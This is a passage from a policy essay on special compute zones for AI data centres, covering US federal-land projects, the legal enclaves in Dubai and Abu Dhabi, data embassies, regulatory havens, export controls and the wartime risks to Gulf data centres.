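In July, the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum for lease negotiations at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). The project would pair a 1 GW data centre with about 2 GW of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. The NNSA stressed that the selection was not a final award.

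Oak Ridge is on hold. The department asked for proposals in October 2025 but is turning them down for now, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026). The department wants to complete leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, another old uranium plant, in Ohio. Portsmouth was not one of the four sites, but the department announced a similar project there in March, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

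In Idaho, companies would have to pay for everything themselves. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* mentions about 44,000 acres, while *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts the land on offer at up to 100,000. The department set no minimum size and planned to use categorical exclusions liberally. But it would not supply a fibre connection or share the laboratory's electricity network or water rights, which makes the site a limited version of a zone. The department expected to announce its choices on 19 December 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, but it does not appear to have named anyone since.

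The Paducah and Savannah River projects are far smaller than 5 GW. The Paducah announcement contains no condition about protecting AI models. NNSA says that any lease at Savannah River is subject to safety and security evaluations, but these may concern the nuclear site more than the models. The leases could still include terms for protecting the models. Those terms would have to bind the tenants, because Brookfield will run the Paducah campus while the AI companies that use it hold the models and employ the people who could copy them.

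### OpenAI, Britain and Europe

OpenAI proposed "AI economic zones" in late 2024, before the institute published its plan. State and federal governments would create the zones together and speed up permits for data centres and power plants. This would give states a formal role, which the institute's plan does not guarantee.

Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025 and chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first. The government helps developers in the zones with planning permission and power connections. As in the Trump order, the emphasis is on building quickly.

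*AI data centres in Europe*, a submission to the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CFG, borrows the institute's term "special compute zones". The proposal would require most EU countries to create at least one zone, starting at 200 MW and growing to between 500 and 1,000 MW by 2030. Authorities would have 180 days to decide on permits, which now take more than two years in most member states. Projects would be approved automatically if authorities missed the deadline. Every zone would offer basic security, and larger countries would also have to support stricter levels for work such as defence and elections.

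Spreading zones across the EU may be necessary to win votes for them, but it loses some of the benefits of concentrating them. CFG also cites Germany's "Solar Valley" as a successful precedent, which is an odd choice because the area's best-known manufacturer, Q-Cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

### The objections

Federal land attracts developers partly because local governments have little control over it, and the institute recommends it for that reason. Many communities want more control. Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoria on data centres, although these do not apply in the city itself. The department has not given local opposition as its reason for pausing. Rhea Data has applied to build a four-million-square-foot data centre and a gas power plant on public land near Boise, Idaho (Dawson, 2026, *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land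 near Boise*). Boise's mayor is among the opponents (McCandless, *Data center project highlights concerns on public land use*).

More such disputes seem likely. The Bureau of Land Management, which controls much of the West, has asked its state directors to identify land for data centres, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers* (2026). But some places want these projects. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said local and state officials strongly supported the one at Paducah. The government could give priority to willing communities, but it would then lose some of the best sites.

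The objection about pollution is harder to answer. The institute accepts that gas must supply much of the power at first, and both Paducah and Savannah River will rely on it. It argues that federal finance would speed up the development of geothermal and nuclear power. Yet a gas plant may need around 20 years to pay for itself, five times as long as the chips last. If cleaner power becomes cheap, either the plant keeps burning gas or its investors lose money, and the investors will probably lobby to keep it running. Building on old industrial sites does at least spare undeveloped land. Paducah's groundwater is already contaminated, and the department expects the cleanup there to last until 2065.

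Residents also worry that utilities will build power plants and lines for data centres and charge households for them. The Trump administration has responded with its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which the Paducah project is to generate more power than it uses and send the surplus to the grid. The margin is narrow, with 2 GW of gas generation for a 1.8 GW campus, and batteries can't widen it because they only store power. Whether households are protected will depend largely on the contract now before Kentucky's regulators, especially on who pays if the data centre closes early.

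The projects create few permanent jobs. Paducah should have about 600, or one for every $165 million or more invested. The department also expects 8,000 construction jobs and higher tax revenue. After construction, the benefit to the area depends mostly on the tax and power terms.

Faster permits also don't increase the supply of scarce equipment. In early 2025 GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A priority order under the DPA would get a data centre its turbine sooner by making another customer wait, perhaps a utility that serves homes. Loans to manufacturers could expand supply, but new factories take time to build. Transmission lines are slow to build too. American companies built about 4,000 miles of them in 2013 and now build closer to 500 miles a year, and a new line takes ten years on average. On-site power plants avoid some of this delay,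 but they need the same scarce turbines. Even with federal land and existing power lines, Paducah will not be complete until six years after the department first listed it.

Companies have built very large clusters without any zone. Elon Musk's xAI set up its first cluster in a former Memphis factory in 122 days in 2024, and OpenAI's partners chose private land in Abilene, Texas, for a campus of about 1.2 GW. These cases weaken the institute's warning that American companies would have to go to the Gulf for power, though they don't show that putting 5 GW on one site would be as easy. xAI also powered the Memphis cluster at first with gas turbines that it ran before local regulators had issued a permit.

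Private building is a more serious problem for the security bargain. The companies with the most valuable models are also best able to buy their own land and power, so they have the least reason to accept burdensome conditions in exchange for a permit. Congress could instead require strong security from every developer of advanced AI, wherever it builds, without creating a zone. This would also keep security-conscious companies from falling behind their rivals.

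## What do the Gulf's legal enclaves offer AI firms, and which laws still reach them?

American special compute zones would speed up permits without changing the courts. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has two business districts that are legal enclaves with English-language courts, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM). Both are trying to attract AI firms, but the country's largest AI data centre is being built outside them. Neither enclave can exempt a company from UAE criminal law, American controls on chips or European rules on AI used in Europe.

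### How the UAE created the enclaves

DIFC Courts' *Federal Law* explains that the UAE amended Article 121 of its constitution, which divides powers between the federation and the emirates, so that the federation could pass a law on financial free zones. Under the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law No. 8 of 2004 Concerning Financial Free Zones* (2004), a federal decree creates each zone and the federal cabinet sets its boundary. Federal civil and commercial laws do not apply inside the zones, but all other federal laws do, including criminal law and the rules against money laundering. Federal inspectors can check that each zone complies.

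The emirate can then write laws to fill the gap. Dubai also conditionally exempts DIFC from many Dubai laws, according to the DFSA, DIFC's financial regulator.

The 2004 law was written with banks in mind. Companies in a zone cannot take deposits from the UAE market or deal in dirhams, the national currency, and must have a physical presence there. The law also allows "supporting activities", which include supplying goods and services to companies and people in the zones, a category broad enough to cover most business software.

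DIFC wrote its own codes on contracts, companies and employment, and its judges look to English law where the codes leave gaps. ADGM applies English common law directly, following the model of Hong Kong and Singapore. According to ADGM's guidance, new rulings by English courts automatically become precedent there, though its judges can depart from them if local circumstances require. ADGM also adopted modified versions of 47 English statutes in 2015, but later changes to those statutes in England don't apply unless ADGM adopts them too.

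ADGM's method lets foreign lawyers look up how courts decided similar cases. This helps less with AI, because English courts have decided few disputes about who pays when an autonomous system makes a mistake.

### An AI firm from licence to lawsuit

Suppose a start-up sells software that helps banks decide who gets a loan. It registers in DIFC, which has offered a licence for AI and coding firms since 2022, and rents a desk there. It probably needs no financial licence because it does not lend. DIFC law governs its employment contracts and, unless the parties choose another law, most of its dealings with a bank in DIFC.

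The start-up must also follow an AI rule that does not apply outside the zone. DIFC (2023) added Regulation 10 to its data-protection rules to cover autonomous systems that process personal data. If the start-up runs the software for the bank, both must tell users what the system does with their data, describe its safeguards, and keep a register of its uses. The system may set its own purposes only within limits that people have defined. For certain high-risk uses, the system must also meet certification requirements, and one of the companies must appoint an "autonomous systems officer". Full enforcement began in January 2026, with fines starting at $25,000 per violation, according to Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026).

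Suppose the bank refuses to pay because the software turned away good customers. Elsewhere in Dubai the parties would usually argue the case in Arabic under federal law, but in DIFC they would do so in English before a single judge, under the Dubai Supreme Legislation Committee's *Law No. (2) of 2025 Concerning Dubai International Financial Centre Courts* (2025). The loser could go to the DIFC Court of Appeal, whose decision is final. If the start-up won, it would still need the courts wherever the bank keeps its money to enforce the judgment. If the start-up had stolen the bank's data, prosecutors would apply federal criminal law.

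Companies with no connection to DIFC can also use its courts if they clearly agree to in writing. This makes the courts more useful to AI firms but weakens the case for moving to DIFC. Companies evidently trust the courts with large disputes. The main Court of First Instance and its specialised divisions received 61 claims worth AED 6.7 billion (about $1.8 billion) in the first half of 2025, according to DIFC Courts.

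### What the centres have attracted

DIFC's main AI figure combines AI with financial technology. DIFC had 1,933 "AI, FinTech and innovation" companies in mid-2026, up 39% in a year, among 10,018 active companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC records industry-leading achievements in H1 2026* (2026). Dubai Media Office's *Dubai International Financial Centre announces landmark annual results for 2025* reports that 200 of the centre's 1,677 AI and fintech organisations that year were AI companies based in its Dubai AI Campus.

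Most of the newcomers DIFC names are financial firms, including the hedge fund Citadel, a JP Morgan advisory business and several insurers. None is a major AI developer. DIFC says it will become the first "AI-native" financial centre by building AI into its regulation and operations, and forecasts 25,000 new jobs. ADGM's headline figures are also about finance. EconoTimes' *Dubai Financial Center Counts 1,134 Regulated Firms as Abu Dhabi Assets Grow* (2026) reports 190 fund and asset managers there at midyear.

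Semafor's *Dubai business hub tops 10,000 companies* (2026) notes that DIFC's figures do not show how large the companies' operations are. The district had 50,200 workers in December 2025, about five for each company now on the register. A company can register there to hold shares, raise money or sign contracts while its engineers and chips are elsewhere. The number of companies therefore measures demand for DIFC's law and address, but it is very weak evidence of AI research or compute there.

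### Where the compute is

The UAE's biggest AI project is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first 1 GW is called Stargate UAE, though people often use that name for the whole site. Khazna Data Centres, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, is developing Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42.

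OpenAI and Oracle will operate the 1 GW cluster, according to TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE*. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to advanced AI models. G42 was in talks with other large American cloud companies about the remaining 4 GW, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

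The first 200 MW of Abu Dhabi's AI campus are late. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, expected them in the third quarter of 2026. On 17 November 2026 IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described them as due in 2026, and no one had publicly confirmed that any capacity was running.

The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which puts it outside both enclaves. DIFC began as about 110 acres of central Dubai. ADGM started on a 114-hectare island (NIPC Gulf, 2016) and has since expanded to a neighbouring island. The original plan for the campus covered 26 square kilometres, more than both enclaves combined.

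Ordinary federal and Abu Dhabi law should therefore govern the buildings and the chips, unless the government has made a separate arrangement. The companies can still put a holding company in ADGM or send their contract disputes to its judges. That would help them resolve a dispute over an unpaid bill, but it would not determine who gets electricity or permission to import chips.

The supply of chips depends on a deal between the US and UAE governments. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) presented the campus as part of a technology partnership between the two countries. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for access to Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000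 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The US programme for building clusters at home largely omits such security terms.

### Data embassies

Foreign customers may hesitate to store data where local courts or police could demand it. A data embassy is meant to remove that worry by keeping data stored abroad under its home country's law. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that protects its servers much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Estonia wanted to keep the state running if an attacker disabled its computers at home.

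Saudi Arabia wants to make a business of hosting data under foreign law. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which describes three types of hub. In a "private hub", a foreign government would have a data centre in the kingdom for its own use, under its own law. In an "extended hub", an outside operator would run the centre under an agreement with that government. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi-based provider would serve private customers and keep their data under the law of an approved foreign state. The consultation closed in May 2025, and it is unclear whether a final law has followed.

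Saudi Arabia has a lot of planned data-centre capacity to sell. Humain, an AI company backed by the country's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026) reports that DataVolt, another company, is hurrying to finish a $1 billion data centre at NEOM, a new development on the Red Sea, and sell its compute abroad.

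A data embassy changes much less than a legal enclave. It limits the host's claim on the data, but the building, the staff and the power supply remain in the host's territory. Other countries can also still claim the data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American cloud provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are.

The effect on AI regulation depends largely on which country's law the customer can choose. If a developer stores a model abroad under the law of a country with strict AI rules, those rules could still apply to the model. A virtual hub might instead let the developer choose a country with weak rules.

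### Could a zone become a haven from AI rules?

Critics of competition between jurisdictions fear a race to the bottom. If AI companies can move easily, each government has a reason to weaken its rules before a rival does, and all may end up with weaker rules than any wanted. Zones could speed this up, because a government can change the rules on a few hectares without a national debate.

The usual reply is that competition can also reveal better rules. In the same debate over American company law, William Cary argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers had good reason to choose sound law.

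Winter's answer works when the people harmed by a bad rule can refuse the deal or demand a lower price, as a bank buying loan software can. A hospital hit by a cyberattack has no such choice if the attackers used a model that a distant zone allowed a company to release without safeguards. Competition between zones may well produce better courts and contract law, but there is much less reason to expect it to produce good rules against large-scale misuse of AI.

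DIFC has so far added AI rules. Noqta calls DIFC's Regulation 10 the most specific AI compliance regime in the Gulf. Since July 2025, DIFC's data law has explicitly covered companies incorporated there even when they process data elsewhere, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dubai International Financial Centre updates data protection law*.

Further proposed changes were open for public consultation until 18 July 2026. According to Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), they would make safety a design requirement and let the data commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. A system already certified abroad might then avoid a second full check in Dubai. Defenders of competition expect this kind of improvement, which lowers costs without weakening the standard. But Regulation 10 covers only personal data and does little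 about a model that could help someone build a weapon, so DIFC's record is weak evidence on whether competition would erode rules for the most dangerous systems.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is offering AI firms something closer to a haven. "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," he told American business leaders in October 2026, according to KSL's *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven*. He also wants to cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries. The tax cut was awaiting Senate approval in early November. Because his offer covers the whole country, it could not serve as a limited trial, as a zone could. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba, warned that companies would use Argentina to test products they could not test in richer countries.

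Representatives of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have met Milei or his aides, but the projects are still mostly plans. Green Capital, a Polish energy company, intends to build a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but has no customer yet. It praises the region's natural advantages, such as wind, a cool climate and empty land, which would attract data centres under stricter rules too. A later president could also reverse Milei's promise, the same commitment problem that hurt Próspera.

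### What a zone cannot switch off

US export controls apply to advanced chips even after they leave the United States. A buyer abroad generally needs American permission to send them on to another restricted country, and often to transfer them to another user in the same country. A DIFC judge can't waive this requirement. Washington can also refuse future sales, a serious threat to a data centre that must replace its chips every few years. But these controls mainly govern who gets the chips, so a firm could meet every American condition and still train a dangerous model with few safety checks.

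The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there or whose systems produce output for use there. The loan start-up would have to comply if it sold its software to a German bank, wherever it was based. The Act classes most software used to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the duties for such systems. The largest fines under the Act, for banned uses of AI, reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

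A haven would still offer some freedom, because the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, and it barely applies to a company that uses its model only internally, outside Europe. Developers who want to avoid safety rules while they build and test a model would gain more from a haven than those who want to sell to Europeans.

The host state can also withdraw the enclaves' autonomy. The federal cabinet sets their boundaries, and the federation could amend the 2004 law. Dubai's ruler appoints the DIFC chief justice, and the courts issue judgments in his name. If the UAE passed a criminal law against training certain models, it would apply in both enclaves at once, because they are exempt only from civil and commercial law. The rulers have a strong reason not to interfere with the courts, since companies would stop using them if they seemed open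 to interference. That reason is weaker in a dispute over a technology that the government treats as a national security matter.

### What the Iran war did

The war that began in February 2026 showed that Gulf data centres face a risk of military attack, which no court could reduce. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, The Straits Times reports, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapping its supposed location.

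Emirati officials are now reconsidering the design. According to people briefed on the plans, the first 1 GW will probably stay where it is with added protection, while the rest will be spread across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, missile and drone interceptors, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Several sites would be harder to destroy than one, but each would need its own power and defences, and linking them to train a single model would be harder than using one large cluster.

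DIFC kept growing through the war. A company can keep its registration and its right to sue in DIFC while its staff work abroad, but it cannot move a damaged data centre.
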